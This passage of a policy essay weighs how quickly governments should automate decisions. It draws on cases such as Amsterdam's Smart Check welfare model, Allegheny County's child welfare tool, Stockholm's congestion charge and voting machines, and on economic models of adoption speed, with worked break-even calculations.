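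### Fast automation that drew little protest

Several governments automated decisions at least as quickly without a comparable scandal. In March 2020 the US Congress approved emergency payments for most households. The tax agency used tax records to work out who qualified and how much they should get, and the first money arrived about two weeks later. By early June the agency had made 159 million payments worth $267 billion.

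Congress's auditors found that the system had sent about 1.1 million payments, worth $1.4 billion, to people who had died. Millions of poor people who did not file tax returns had to claim separately, and many missed the money at first. Politicians complained about the errors, but nobody seriously proposed having officials decide each case by hand.

Togo began paying informal workers in April 2020, within weeks of its first pandemic restrictions. People registered by phone, software checked their occupation and home district against the voter roll, and those who qualified received money on their phones almost at once. A 2018 Pennsylvania law required the courts and police to seal certain old criminal cases automatically, and they sealed more than 30 million in the year from June 2019.

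These systems mostly gave people something, whereas Robodebt and MiDAS took money away. They applied simple rules to records the government already held, so officials did not have to guess what a person had done. An error usually cost the government money. Someone the system missed was no worse off than before and could often still claim. In the United States and Pennsylvania, a legislature had also ordered the change.

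A system that draws little protest has not necessarily worked well. A poor family that the US tax agency missed may not have known it qualified, and it had less reason to protest than a family facing a false debt. The English regulator could probably have avoided protest by making every error in the student's favour, but that would have disadvantaged other students.

A better test would be a system that imposes losses accurately and is introduced quickly. France's speed cameras are a partial example. The government began installing them in late 2003 and had hundreds in place within two years, and a national centre processed the fines largely automatically. Researchers later estimated that the programme reduced the rate of fatal crashes by about a fifth. Most drivers tolerated the cameras for 15 years, although they often had to pay a deposit before contesting a fine.

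Then, in the winter of 2018–19, protesters damaged about 60 percent of the cameras, according to the interior minister. The government had recently lowered the speed limit on many rural roads and planned to raise fuel taxes. Protesters attacked the cameras because they rejected these policies and saw the fines as another tax, not because the cameras had become less accurate. A benefits office could face the same reaction if it used accurate software to enforce a rule that claimants thought unjust, and a slower launch would not make the rule fairer.

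## Does going slowly earn trust?

Trust has grown after some slow introductions and not after others. Amsterdam spent about four years preparing a welfare algorithm and never won over the benefit recipients it consulted. The Netherlands and Germany used voting machines for years and then withdrew them. Electronic line-calling in tennis gained acceptance over two decades, but Stockholm's congestion charge gained support much faster, after a rushed launch across the whole city. Nobody introduced the same system quickly in one place and slowly in another, so these cases can suggest what helps build trust but cannot isolate the effect of pace.

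### Amsterdam's Smart Check

In Amsterdam, a caseworker reads each welfare application and passes suspicious ones to investigators, who can demand bank records, summon the applicant or visit the home unannounced. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong. In 2019 the city began designing Smart Check, a model that would choose which applications to investigate. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) reports that officials hoped to investigate fewer people and find errors in a larger share of the cases they did investigate. After the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, they also wanted to show that a city could build such a system fairly.

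Smart Check gave each application a risk score based on 15 facts, such as the applicant's assets, past benefits and number of registered addresses. It did not use gender, nationality or age, and it left out postcodes because they can reveal ethnicity. The city chose a type of model whose calculations staff can follow, and trained it on 3,400 past investigations.

The city also had to decide what fairness meant. An investigative newsroom's analysis, Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, gives figures for the first version of the model that support opposite conclusions:

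- The model wrongly flagged 17.7 percent of all non-Dutch applicants and 13.7 percent of all Dutch applicants, which suggests bias against non-Dutch people.
- Among the people it flagged, it was wrong about 33 percent of the non-Dutch applicants and 40 percent of the Dutch ones, which suggests bias against Dutch people.

If two groups make errors at different rates, a model generally cannot be equal on both measures. The city chose to equalise the share of all people in each group whom the model wrongly flagged, so that unfounded investigations would be spread evenly between the groups.

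Developers then ran the model on real applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Investigators checked the applications it flagged, but their findings had no effect on the applicants. The model wrongly flagged people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as people with a Western one. The city also tested its caseworkers, which public bodies rarely do, and found that they wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often.

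The developers changed how much weight past cases carried in the training data, and the gap between Western and non-Western applicants almost vanished. In internal tests, the adjusted model was also 20 percent better than caseworkers at finding applications that needed investigation. But the adjustment widened the gap between full-time parents and other applicants, which the city had not checked.

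The city's Participation Council, a body of up to 15 benefit recipients and representatives of interest groups, opposed Smart Check. When the city presented the system in late 2021, the council argued that using age as a sign of fraud was discriminatory, and that analysing everyone's personal data was disproportionate when only about 3 percent of applications were fraudulent. In March 2022 it advised the city to stop. The city removed age and some other variables but went ahead, and the council stopped taking part. Elected city councillors heard about the pilot only in March 2023, shortly before it began.

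#### The pilot

In the mid-2023 pilot, Smart Check screened nearly 1,600 new applications, and the people it flagged could now face real investigations. Lighthouse Reports found that the number of investigations rose, while the share that uncovered a problem barely changed. The bias had also reversed, with the model wrongly flagging women 22 percent more often than men, and Dutch applicants more often than others.

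The city gives a more favourable account on Openresearch.amsterdam. It reports that the model appeared to work better than the old method and raised fewer false alarms, and that the bias test was inconclusive. Lighthouse Reports' analysis deserves more weight because it is more detailed and the newsroom published its data. But the model replaced the caseworkers' screening during the pilot, so nobody could compare the two on the same applications.

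The extra investigations were probably easy to fix, because a higher cut-off score would have reduced the number of applicants the model flagged. More than half of the training cases had warranted investigation, whereas caseworkers normally flagged about 7 percent of applicants, so the model overestimated how many applications were faulty.

The question of bias was harder to settle, partly because the pilot was small. Suppose the model flagged 160 of the 1,600 applicants, half of them wrongly, and equal numbers of men and women applied. A 22 percent gap would mean about 44 wrongly flagged women and 36 wrongly flagged men, a difference that could easily be due to chance. To detect a gap that size reliably, the city would need about ten times as many applications, which would take roughly three years to collect.

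In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman responsible, stopped the project because the city could not be certain that the model did not discriminate. The project's manager had wanted to test for another 12 months, but even that might not have been long enough to be certain. The city council accepted the decision the following April. The city estimated that the project had cost about €535,000.

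#### Was this a success or a failure?

Going slowly worked well as a test. After 1,600 applications, the city learned that the model's advantage in internal tests disappeared in real use. Michigan issued more than 20,000 false findings of fraud before it stopped. If Smart Check was no better than the caseworkers, holding it back also did applicants little harm.

The pilot failed to earn trust. Anke van der Vliet, a member of the Participation Council, said that the members had distrusted the system from the start, and the pilot gave them no reason to change their minds. Harry Bodaar, a welfare policy adviser who had supported the project, said in 2025 that the city would not use AI to assess welfare applicants again.

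The city went back to caseworkers even though its own test had found them biased, and it has repeatedly postponed a promised report on human bias in the process. It required the model to be free of discrimination beyond doubt, a standard its staff had already failed to meet. Van der Vliet said the welfare recipients on the council had always considered the old process discriminatory.

More time would probably not have won the recipients over, because they and their advocates wanted higher benefits, less paperwork and less suspicion. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, asked why it did not build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to welfare but had not applied.

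### Allegheny County's child welfare tool

Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, also prepared carefully, and it kept its system. It launched the Allegheny Family Screening Tool in August 2016 after two years of exploration. It had hired Stanford University researchers months before the launch to evaluate the tool's effects, according to Allegheny County DHS's *Impact Evaluation Summary of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019). The county also commissioned and published an ethical analysis and a separate study of how staff used the tool.

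The tool helps staff decide which reports of child neglect to investigate:

1. It gathers county records on the people named in a report, including past contact with child protection services, courts and jail. Race is not an input.
2. It predicts whether a court would remove each child from home within two years if the county investigated, and converts the highest risk in the household into a score from 1 to 20.
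3. If the score is above 17 and a child is 16 or younger, the county investigates unless a supervisor decides otherwise. In most other cases, staff see the score and make their own decision.
4. A different caseworker investigates without seeing the score, so the score should not directly influence what the investigator concludes.

Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince's *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool* (2019) counted a decision to investigate as accurate if the county took further action, and a decision not to investigate as accurate if nobody reported the child again within two months. By that standard, the tool moderately improved accuracy, according to Child Welfare Monitor's *Using algorithms in child welfare* (2023). The same researchers' second evaluation found smaller racial differences in outcomes and some evidence that the difference in removals had disappeared, according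 to Allegheny County DHS's *Impact Evaluation of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2023).

*Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, July 2026) is the most detailed study. It examined 79,725 neglect reports from 2010 to 2019. Before the tool was introduced, staff were 11 percentage points more likely to investigate a report about a Black child than one about a white child. Afterwards, that gap was about 3 points smaller, and the gap in removals within three months had fallen by about half. Unnecessary investigations and missed cases both became less common among Black and white children.

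Two of the three researchers helped develop the tool, although the independent evaluations reached similar conclusions. A more basic weakness is that these studies identify errors largely by what the county did next, so if the county wrongly removes a child, they still count the decision to investigate as correct.

Staff seem to have used the tool with some judgement. Rittenhouse and colleagues describe an earlier study which found that, when a technical fault produced incorrect scores, staff were less likely to follow them. By contrast, many people in the experiments on AI advice could not tell good advice from bad.

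The tool still has critics. NCCPR (2019), a group that campaigns against unnecessary child removals, called the score an invisible "scarlet number" and objected that the racial gap had narrowed because the county opened more cases on white families. The later study's simplest comparison weakens part of this objection, because staff investigated reports about white children about as often as before and reports about Black children about 4 percentage points less often. The drop is smaller in comparisons that adjust for other changes.

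Other researchers calculated in 2022 that Allegheny's tool alone would have produced a larger racial gap than the staff who could overrule it did. Oregon abandoned a similar tool that year after the Associated Press reported concerns about Allegheny's. In 2023 the AP reported that the US Justice Department was looking into whether Allegheny's tool discriminated against disabled people.

Ten years of use and mostly favourable evidence have not ended the dispute. One reason may be that families cannot see what the tool does. Families that the county leaves alone because of a low score never learn this, and those it investigates cannot tell whether the score affected the decision. The impact evaluations measured decisions, not residents' trust, so they do not show how widely people share the critics' view.

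### Stockholm's congestion charge

Stockholm's congestion charge involves no AI, but it is the clearest case in which public support was measured before, during and after a trial. Drivers paid 1 to 2 euros each time they entered or left the inner city on a weekday.

Stockholm's congestion charge had a poor start. In 2002 the city's Social Democratic mayor promised not to introduce road tolls, but the party then needed the Greens' support to form a national government, and the Greens demanded a full-scale trial. *The Stockholm congestion charges* (Eliasson, 2014) recounts that even supporters feared rushed preparation would make the charge fail and block the idea for years. The trial covered the whole inner city and ran for seven months from January 2006. The government then switched the charge off, residents voted to bring it back, and it returned permanently in 2007.

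The table shows the share of people who said they would vote for the charge, leaving out those who did not know.

| Survey | Stage | Support |
|---|---|---|
| 2004 | Public debate before the trial | 43% |
| 2005 | Shortly before the trial | 34% |
| April 2006 | Four months into the trial | 53% |
| December 2007 | Four months after the permanent start | 65% |
| 2010 | Three years of permanent use | 67% |
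| 2011 | Four years of permanent use | 68% |

The 2007 and 2010 surveys covered only the city, where support was about 3 points higher than in the whole county. That difference is too small to explain the rise. In the September 2006 referendum, 53 percent voted in favour, matching that spring's survey.

Traffic into and out of the inner city fell by about 22 percent, and congestion fell by 30 to 50 percent. But Eliasson (2014), in *The Stockholm congestion pricing syndrome*, found that better traffic explains only a small part of the change in opinion. People's beliefs about whether the charge reduced congestion changed little between 2004 and 2011. Even among those who thought it had no effect, support more than tripled from its lowest point. Among drivers who often paid the charge, support rose from 15 to 53 percent.

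Eliasson offers several possible explanations. People may judge an unfamiliar policy by comparing it with something they already have views about, and they may compare it with a tax at first and an environmental measure later. They may also resist any change, which works against a policy before it starts and protects it afterwards. Some drivers found that the problems they had feared did not happen.

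People also gave unreliable accounts of how their own views had changed. In 2006, 29 percent said they had become more positive about the charge that year. In 2007, only 13 percent said they had become more positive in 2006. An institution that wants to know whether its system has gained support should therefore survey people before and after the launch instead of relying on their memories.

Support for Stockholm's congestion charge fell by 9 points during the debate before the trial, then rose by 19 points by the trial's fourth month. This is good evidence that support can grow quickly once people live with a policy, but weak evidence for going slowly, because a government that waited for approval would have seen support fall.

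The referendum also gave the charge an authority that familiarity could not, though not everyone affected had a binding vote. Some surrounding municipalities held their own referendums, and a majority of all votes cast was against the charge, but only municipalities where polls showed opposition chose to hold one. *Long‑Term Effects of the Swedish Congestion Charges* reports that public support fell slightly after the charges were revised.

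### Voting machines in the Netherlands and Germany

Dutch municipalities adopted electronic voting machines gradually, and by 2006 most Dutch voters used them. That October, a campaign group called We Do Not Trust Voting Computers showed on television that it could replace the chips in a common model within minutes and change the results. It also showed that radio signals from a machine could reveal how someone had voted. The government withdrew some machines before that November's election, and in 2008 it decided to return to paper ballots.

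German cities began using similar voting machines in the late 1990s, and about 2 million people voted on them in the 2005 federal election. In 2009 the Federal Constitutional Court ruled that their use in that election had been unconstitutional, because citizens must be able to check the essential steps of an election without specialist knowledge. The court saw no sign that the machines had miscounted and let the election result stand.

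More years of use would not have met the court's requirement, because voters would still have been unable to check any more than they could at the start. A machine that also printed a paper ballot for the voter to read might have met it on the first day. The Dutch case also shows that acceptance can be fragile. Most voters had used the machines without complaint, but they had little basis for judging whether the machines were secure, and one demonstration was enough to start the machines' withdrawal.

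Elections are unusually hard to check because the ballot is secret, so voters cannot find out whether the machine recorded their choices. The closest equivalent in a benefits office is a fraud score that the claimant cannot see.

### Line calls in tennis

Professional tennis automated its line calls in stages. The main system, Hawk-Eye, tracks the ball with several cameras and calculates where it landed. Pressure to use it grew after line judges and an umpire made several bad calls against Serena Williams at the 2004 US Open.

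- From 2006, players at some tournaments could challenge a few calls in each set. A screen then showed the calculated landing point to the players, the umpire and the crowd.
- In 2017 a tournament for young players in Milan let the system make every call.
- In 2020, during the pandemic, the US Open replaced line judges on most of its courts, and the Australian Open replaced them on all courts the next year.
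- In 2025 the men's tour adopted automatic calls across its tournaments, and Wimbledon dropped its line judges after 147 years.

During the challenge stage, the machine reviewed human decisions, whereas officials usually review software. Only about three in ten challenges succeeded, so spectators saw for years that the judges were often right and that the system caught their mistakes. David Almog and colleagues later found that umpires made fewer mistakes overall once players could challenge them, but became more likely to call a ball in when it was out.

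In tennis, replays from the electronic line-calling system made it look more certain than it was. The sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans pointed out in 2008 that the replays showed an exact landing point without the margin of error, which is a few millimetres. On clay courts the ball leaves a mark, so players can compare it with the system's call. In 2025 Alexander Zverev photographed a mark in Madrid that he thought contradicted the system. The French Open, which is played on clay, kept its line judges that year.

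At Wimbledon in 2025, an operator mistakenly switched off part of the electronic line-calling system during a match, and it missed several calls. Some players also doubted its accuracy. The organisers kept the system but changed it so that operators could no longer switch it off by hand. They may have kept it partly because people had watched it work for nearly two decades, but abandoning it would also have been awkward because the line judges had gone.

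Tennis may be an easy case because both players face the same system, and neither knows in advance whom its errors will hurt. A benefits office and a claimant don't share the risk of errors in this way.

### Canada's visa triage

Canada's immigration department began using software to help process online visitor visa applications from China and India in 2018, and extended it to all visitor applications from abroad in 2022. The software sorts applications by complexity and finds some of the simple ones eligible. An officer then checks whether those applicants are barred for other reasons, such as security. Only officers can refuse an application, and they do so without seeing the software's analysis.

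The department also published a risk assessment and an outside review. The reviewers suggested trying more complex models, but the department kept a simple decision tree, which sorts cases through a series of yes-or-no tests, because it is easier to explain.

Little of this helps applicants understand what happened to them. *Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) compared the official documents with 3,227 Reddit posts about Canadian immigration, about 5 percent of which clearly concerned visitor visas. Applicants asked one another how much money they needed in the bank, whether having an American visa helped and how long they would wait. One described a friend who reported having C$1,500 for a four-hour stopover and was refused for having too little money.

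The official assessment rated the system's effect on people's rights as "little to no impact". Applicants described waits that affected weddings, job offers and care. One pregnant woman wanted her parents to visit for the birth and feared that another refusal would harm their later applications.

The study does not show that the algorithm caused these problems. Officers make the refusals, and the applicants rarely mentioned how the software worked. People who received a visa quickly also have less reason to ask for help online. Still, applicants cannot easily tell which tools handled their files. Officers also use Chinook, a separate spreadsheet tool that summarises applications, and immigration lawyers have criticised it for encouraging generic refusals. Suspicion of one tool could therefore spread to the other, even if the department introduced the other carefully.

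The published documents could help an auditor judge the system, but an applicant cannot learn from them how much money is enough. Das and colleagues also argue that the software mainly speeds up routine applications, so people with complicated cases gain little from it.

### What accompanied growing support

The table compares the cases on the points that seem most likely to matter. Only Stockholm has repeated surveys, so the evidence for the other outcomes is weaker.

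| Case | Pace | What affected people could check | Who could stop it | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smart Check | About four years of preparation, then a pilot | Its design, but not its effect on their own case | City officials and councillors | Recipients opposed it; the city withdrew it |
| Allegheny | Two years of preparation, then countywide | Published evaluations, but not their own score | The county | Still in use and disputed |
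| Stockholm | Rushed, across the whole inner city | Traffic and their own bills | Voters | Support doubled from its lowest point |
| Voting machines | Gradual, over many years | Almost nothing | Governments and courts | Both countries withdrew them |
| Tennis | In stages, over two decades | Replays, and marks on clay | Tournament organisers | Most major tournaments adopted it |
| Canadian visas | In stages, over four years | Official documents, but not the reasons for their result | The department | Still in use; applicants confused |

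Ordinary people could watch the system work in both cases where acceptance clearly grew. But in the Stockholm surveys, support also rose among people who saw no improvement in traffic, so seeing that a feared harm has not happened may matter as much as seeing a benefit. Visibility can also reduce acceptance, because people may turn away from a machine after watching it fail, a reaction known as algorithm aversion.

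The option to stop a system seems to matter most when someone other than its promoters holds it. Stockholm's voters knew that they could end the congestion charge. Amsterdam did stop Smart Check, but benefit recipients could not rely on this in advance, because officials had already overridden their advice once. A benefits office could copy Stockholm by setting a date when its system will end unless elected representatives vote to continue it. One referendum is weak evidence that it matters who holds the option, and some of the support for the charge came after the vote.

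The ability to check a system is easier to defend as a requirement for legitimacy than as a way to win public support. Dutch voters accepted voting machines they could not check, and the German court would have objected to such machines even if every voter had been content with them.

The stakes were also lower for Stockholm's drivers, who paid a few euros, and tennis players, who lost a point, than for a welfare applicant who could be investigated at home or a parent who could lose a child. People may accept new systems more easily when errors do them little harm. Smart Check also never proved better than the caseworkers, so we don't know whether Amsterdam's recipients would have come to trust a system that wrongly flagged far fewer of them.

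## How can the right speed be worked out?

No past case shows how much a slow launch reduces the risk that a system will be withdrawn after a court ruling, scandal or political reversal, but an office can calculate how large the reduction would have to be to justify the delay. It does this by comparing the extra errors from a staged rollout with those that would follow a withdrawal. Economists have also modelled how fast to adopt a risky technology, and they disagree mainly because they make different assumptions about how people discover harm and whether an adopter can go back.

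### The break-even point

In the invented benefits office, officials get 12,000 of 100,000 claims wrong each year and the system would get 7,000 wrong. Suppose the office moves a quarter of its claims to the system each year. In the first year officials still decide three-quarters of the claims, which leaves 3,750 avoidable errors. That falls to 2,500 in the second year, 1,250 in the third and none in the fourth. In total, the staged rollout leads to 7,500 more errors than switching at once.

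If a withdrawal kept the system out for ten years, it would leave 50,000 avoidable errors. Let *F* be the chance of such a withdrawal after a fast launch and *G* the chance after a staged one. Staging pays if

(*F* − *G*) × 50,000 > 7,500,

so it has to lower the chance by more than 15 percentage points. Cutting the chance from 30 to 10 percent would justify the four years, but cutting it from 20 to 10 percent would not. If the chance after a fast launch is already below 15 percent, no staged rollout at this pace can pay for itself by preventing withdrawal.

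The number of claims, the size of the accuracy gap and the harm per error all cancel out, because they affect both sides equally. The office needs to know only how much use is lost to staging, here a year and a half's worth, and how long the withdrawal would last. The table shows by how many percentage points each plan would have to reduce the chance of withdrawal.

| Plan | Avoidable errors | 5-year withdrawal | 10-year withdrawal | 20-year withdrawal |
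|---|---|---|---|---|
| A quarter of claims each year | 7,500 | 30 | 15 | 7.5 |
| Wait a year, then switch all claims | 5,000 | 20 | 10 | 5 |
| 5 percent of claims for a year, then the rest | 4,750 | 19 | 9.5 | 4.8 |
| A quarter of claims every three months | 1,875 | 7.5 | 3.8 | 1.9 |

The four-year plan does more harm than making every claimant wait a year. Taking the same four steps three months apart does a quarter as much harm.

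Nobody knows how long a withdrawal would last. Michigan stopped issuing fully automated fraud findings in 2015, and by March 2026 another of its departments was using AI to check food-aid cases, so ten years is a reasonable guess. It could be much longer. *We Need Strong Preconditions For Using Simulations In Policy* (2026) cites research finding that public opinion of nuclear power took more than forty years to recover after an accident. A forty-year withdrawal would lower the break-even point to 3.8 points. But a withdrawal would probably be shorter than that, because a government can use a technology that people dislike, and a wrong refusal frightens people less than a reactor accident.

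Trouble with one system can also lead other institutions to drop theirs, as Oregon did with its child welfare tool after reports about Pennsylvania's. If a scandal in one office stopped five offices of the same size from using such systems for ten years, those five would make 250,000 avoidable errors. A four-year rollout in the first office would then be worthwhile even if it lowered the chance of scandal by only 3 percentage points.

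### What the calculation assumes

The calculation treats every error as equally harmful and leaves out errors that a bad launch would cause directly. In the earlier example, a hidden fault had a one-in-ten chance of wrongly refusing an extra 30,000 claimants in the first year. If the office started with a quarter of its claims and fixed the fault before expanding, the fault would affect only 7,500 people. Staging would therefore prevent an average of 2,250 errors, and the break-even point would fall from 15 points to 10.5.

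The accuracy gap may also change. If it starts at five percentage points and widens by half a point a year as the software improves, the staged rollout leaves 8,000 avoidable errors, while a ten-year withdrawal starting in year five leaves 92,500 because the better versions go unused. The break-even point falls to about 9 percentage points.

Economists often discount future harms, meaning they give them less weight. This has the opposite effect, because the harm from staging comes first. At a discount rate of 4 percent a year, the break-even point for a withdrawal starting in year five rises to about 20 points. People disagree about whether a family's hunger in ten years should count for less than a family's hunger today.

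A staged rollout might not lower the chance of withdrawal. It gives opponents more time to organise, and support for Stockholm's congestion charge fell during the debate before the trial.

### Learning by waiting

The best-known economic argument for gradual adoption comes from Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*. Their model concerns a whole economy, and works as follows:

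1. Each sector can use an old technology or a new one that improves faster.
2. The new technology may turn out to have very harmful uses. In their numerical example the chance is 20 percent, and the harm, if it comes, takes 20 years on average to appear.
3. When the harm appears, some sectors cannot switch back. In the example, each sector using the technology has a one-in-two chance of being stuck with it.
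4. Each year without a disaster makes one seem less likely. In the example, the estimated chance that the technology is dangerous falls from 20 percent to about 13 percent after ten years and 8 percent after twenty.
5. A sector should switch once its yearly gain is greater than the expected loss, which depends on the chance of a disaster that year, the chance of being stuck and the size of the loss.

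Sectors with the least to lose should switch first, and others should follow as the danger comes to seem smaller and the new technology's advantage grows. Switching everything at once would leave half the economy stuck if the disaster happened. In the example, full adoption should take about 40 years if the new technology improves by 2.6 percent a year.

If the technology improves by 3.8 percent a year, full adoption should take almost 60 years. Surprisingly, faster improvement calls for slower adoption in the model, for two reasons. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that a more capable technology does more damage when it goes wrong, so the losses in a sector that cannot stop using it grow as it improves. Faster growth also makes the distant future more valuable relative to the next few years, so a permanent loss matters more relative to a short delay.

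Suppose a stuck sector loses 2 units a year, and the loss grows at the same rate as the technology improves. With a discount rate of 4 percent, the total loss in today's terms is 2 / (0.04 − 0.026), or about 143 units, if the technology improves by 2.6 percent a year. If it improves by 3.8 percent a year, the total is 2 / (0.04 − 0.038), or 1,000 units.

This result depends on damage growing with capability. In the online appendix, Acemoglu and Lensman show that if damage stays fixed, adoption should be faster when progress is faster. The same is true in sectors where the damage is small compared with what the new technology produces.

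The damage in a benefits office is probably closer to fixed, because a more capable system would normally make fewer errors on the same claims and each error would do the same harm. Damage would grow if the office gave more capable systems wider powers, such as seizing wages as well as calculating benefits. Acemoglu and Lensman are mainly concerned with harms such as disinformation, mass unemployment and cyberattacks, and they assume that society learns about these at the same rate however many sectors use the technology. A benefits office cannot count on that, because it may not find out how its system handles incomplete files until it uses the system on real ones.

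### Learning by use

Gans (2024) changes this assumption in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*. In the model, harm can be discovered only through use, and wider use makes discovery more likely. If the adopter can also reverse the adoption, it may be right to adopt a technology that is expected to do harm at first.

Suppose there is a 40 percent chance that the benefits system has a serious fault. A sound system would prevent 5,000 errors a year, and a faulty one would add 10,000. In the first year, the office should expect 0.4 × 10,000 − 0.6 × 5,000, or 1,000, more errors than officials would make. But running the system for a year shows the office whether it is sound, which the office would never learn if it refused to start until the system looked safe. Officials then take over again if the system is faulty, and otherwise the office keeps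 it and prevents another 5,000 errors. The office should therefore expect to prevent 0.6 × 5,000, or 3,000, errors in the second year, and 2,000 over the two years together.

Gans assumes that the chance of discovering harm rises in proportion to use, so a trial on 1 percent of cases has only a 1 percent chance of revealing a problem. This seems too pessimistic for errors that an office can check. In the example, the faulty system would get 22 percent of claims wrong and the sound one 7 percent, so an audit of 1,000 decisions would find about 220 errors or about 70, a large enough difference to tell which system the office has. Using the system on 1,000 claims in the first year would prevent almost 3,000 errors on average over the two years, compared with 2,000 for full use from the start.

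A small trial is worse than full use if the system is probably sound. With a 5 percent chance of a fault, full use prevents about 9,000 errors over two years, while a year-long trial on 1,000 claims prevents about 4,800. A month-long trial prevents only about 350 fewer errors than full use. Gans's assumption is more realistic for harms that a small trial would miss, such as claimants changing what they write once they learn what succeeds, or appeals overwhelming the tribunals.

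### Where the models agree

Much of the disagreement disappears once an office knows how it will discover harm and whether it can undo the change. The table shows Gans's results, comparing each case with one in which nobody learns anything.

| | The office can go back to officials | The office cannot go back |
|---|---|---|
| Harm appears only through use | Adopt sooner | Adopt more slowly if the system looks beneficial; otherwise a small start may be worthwhile |
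| Harm appears without use | Learning makes no difference to the first step | Adopt more slowly if the system looks beneficial; otherwise learning makes no difference |

Acemoglu and Lensman's argument belongs in the bottom right and Gans's main argument in the top left, but the two have more in common than the papers' titles suggest. Acemoglu and Lensman say that trying the technology in a few sectors could be worthwhile if it helps people learn, though they leave this question to future research. In a commentary, Gans (2024) called for continual research into harms and for ways to make adoption easier to reverse.

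An office can partly choose where it stands in the table. It can go faster if it keeps enough trained officials to take the claims back, while dismissing them in the first month creates a reason to go slowly. The office can weigh the cost of paying officials to stay against the errors from a four-year rollout.

Two more recent papers combine waiting and trying. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, propose that a regulator first choose between immediate release and a controlled trial, then use the trial's results to release or withdraw the system. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, model a developer who knows at least as much as the regulator but is more willing to take risks. In their solution, the regulator caps how far the technology can expand in each period at the level it would choose if it were in charge, and adjusts the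 cap as evidence arrives. If such a developer still expands more slowly than the cap allows, it has probably seen a reason for caution, and the regulator benefits too.

A ministry could let an agency automate up to a quarter of its claims and raise the limit when audits go well. This would restrain an agency that wants to go too fast, but it wouldn't help with managers who delay to avoid blame.

### The value of keeping options open

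Waiting can be valuable even if a system is already good enough to use, because the office may be able to choose a much better one later. Economists call this option value. It exists because someone who has not committed can take the opportunity if things go well and decline it if they go badly.

*Pilot Early, Commit Late* (Tewari, 2026) applies this idea to a firm that can deploy an AI system now, run a pilot or wait. A firm that deploys pays a large cost it cannot recover and earns money immediately, but benefits from only part of any later improvement in AI. A pilot costs less and earns nothing, but the firm learns how to use AI well. After piloting or waiting, the firm sees how much AI has improved and deploys only if doing so is profitable.

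In Tewari's example, AI is expected to become 1.8 times as capable. If the deployed system can absorb only 20 percent of that improvement, the pilot is worth 0.117 units, waiting 0.014 and deployment −0.098. If the system can absorb 80 percent, deployment is worth 0.358 and becomes the best choice. Faster progress strengthens the case for a pilot when the system is hard to upgrade. If AI is expected to become 2.4 times as capable, the pilot's value rises to 0.726, while deploying a system that can absorb 20 percent of the improvement is worth 0.016. Tewari works at a firm that invests in AI, and chose these numbers to illustrate the model.

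An office whose software lets it swap language models can start early and still benefit from better ones. But if the law requires fresh approval for each version, the office must keep the old model until the new one is approved, even if switching is technically easy. A pilot is of little use if the office learns only how one model behaves. It is more useful to build a set of correctly decided claims for testing any later system.

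### When the adopter is a government

Tewari's firm counts only its own profits. In a benefits office, most of the gain from better decisions goes to claimants, while the cost of the system comes out of the office's budget. An office that counts only its own gains and costs will therefore undervalue starting early. It may also launch a bad system too quickly if the system saves money by refusing people, because claimants bear those losses. Acemoglu and Lensman find that firms likewise adopt too fast when they bear only part of the damage.

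A firm can abandon a pilot and lose no more than it spent. A government may have to reopen the decisions, repay people and defend itself in court, as Australia did after Robodebt. It must also keep the service running, so it needs officials who can take over. A government pilot therefore limits losses only if the system is restricted in what it can do to people, for example by having an official check every refusal.

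Competition pushes firms to hurry because customers may go elsewhere. Public offices don't face this pressure because claimants can't. But a government can share what it learns among its offices. If one office's pilot is a good test for 50 others, it may be worth running even if that office alone would not recover the cost.

### Adding legitimacy

None of these economic models includes legitimacy. They mainly address the risk that an adopter will be stuck with a bad or outdated system. The argument for going slowly for the sake of legitimacy concerns almost the opposite risk, that a backlash will leave an office without a good system.

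The calculation should treat the right to decide as a constraint and exclude any plan the law forbids, however many errors that leaves. It can account for perceived legitimacy through the chance that the system is withdrawn. Suppose a system launched quickly has a 10 percent chance of withdrawal in each of its first four years, or 34 percent in total. If staging cuts the yearly chance to 4 percent, the total falls by 19 points to 15 percent, which is enough to justify the four-year plan. If staging cuts the yearly chance only to 6 percent, the total falls by about 12 points, which is not enough. The answer therefore depends on a difference of two percentage points a year, which nobody can currently measure.

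Two models also describe how trust changes. In *Stability of AI Governance Systems* (Lai, Liang and Huang, 2026), people's trust depends on their starting views, the people around them and recent controversies, and earlier controversies can set off new ones. In the simplest version, trust does not affect controversy. If 60 percent of one month's extra controversy carries over to the next and also sparks new controversy equal to another 30 percent, the total falls by 10 percent a month, and about a third remains after ten months. If the new controversy is 50 percent instead, the total grows by 10 percent a month and reaches 2.6 times its original size after ten months.

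In this model, whether a scandal fades does not depend on its size. Starting in one district would make the first scandal smaller, but it would prevent a collapse of trust only if it also weakened the feedback, perhaps because the office could correct a few hundred errors before they led to more stories. Lai and colleagues have not estimated the strength of these effects from data. They also warn that a stable system may be unfair or illegitimate.

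Ray (2026), in *The Evolutionary Dynamics of AI, Politicization, Contestation, and Trust in Science Funding*, simulates an agency that uses AI to review grant applications while scientists and the public react. In the basic version, trust collapses and the backlog remains. When Ray makes public acceptance rebuild trust about twice as fast, trust recovers fully but the backlog is the same. The outcome for trust depends on how readily the public accepts AI review, not on how fast the agency adopts it. It also depends on early resistance, since trust recovers if 7 percent of scientists resist at first and collapses if 20 percent do.

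Ray suggests that consultation and explanation could make trust recover faster, but assumes the size of this effect. These simulations show how trust could behave, but an office cannot use them to work out how much a slower launch would help.

### What data would settle it

To estimate the effect of pace, researchers would need a record of automated systems that includes those that ran without incident, because the best-known systems are known for failing. For each system, the record should give the launch date, the share of cases it handled each month, and its audited error rate. If an office withdrew the system, the record should also give the date and reason, when a comparable system returned, and whether other offices changed their plans.

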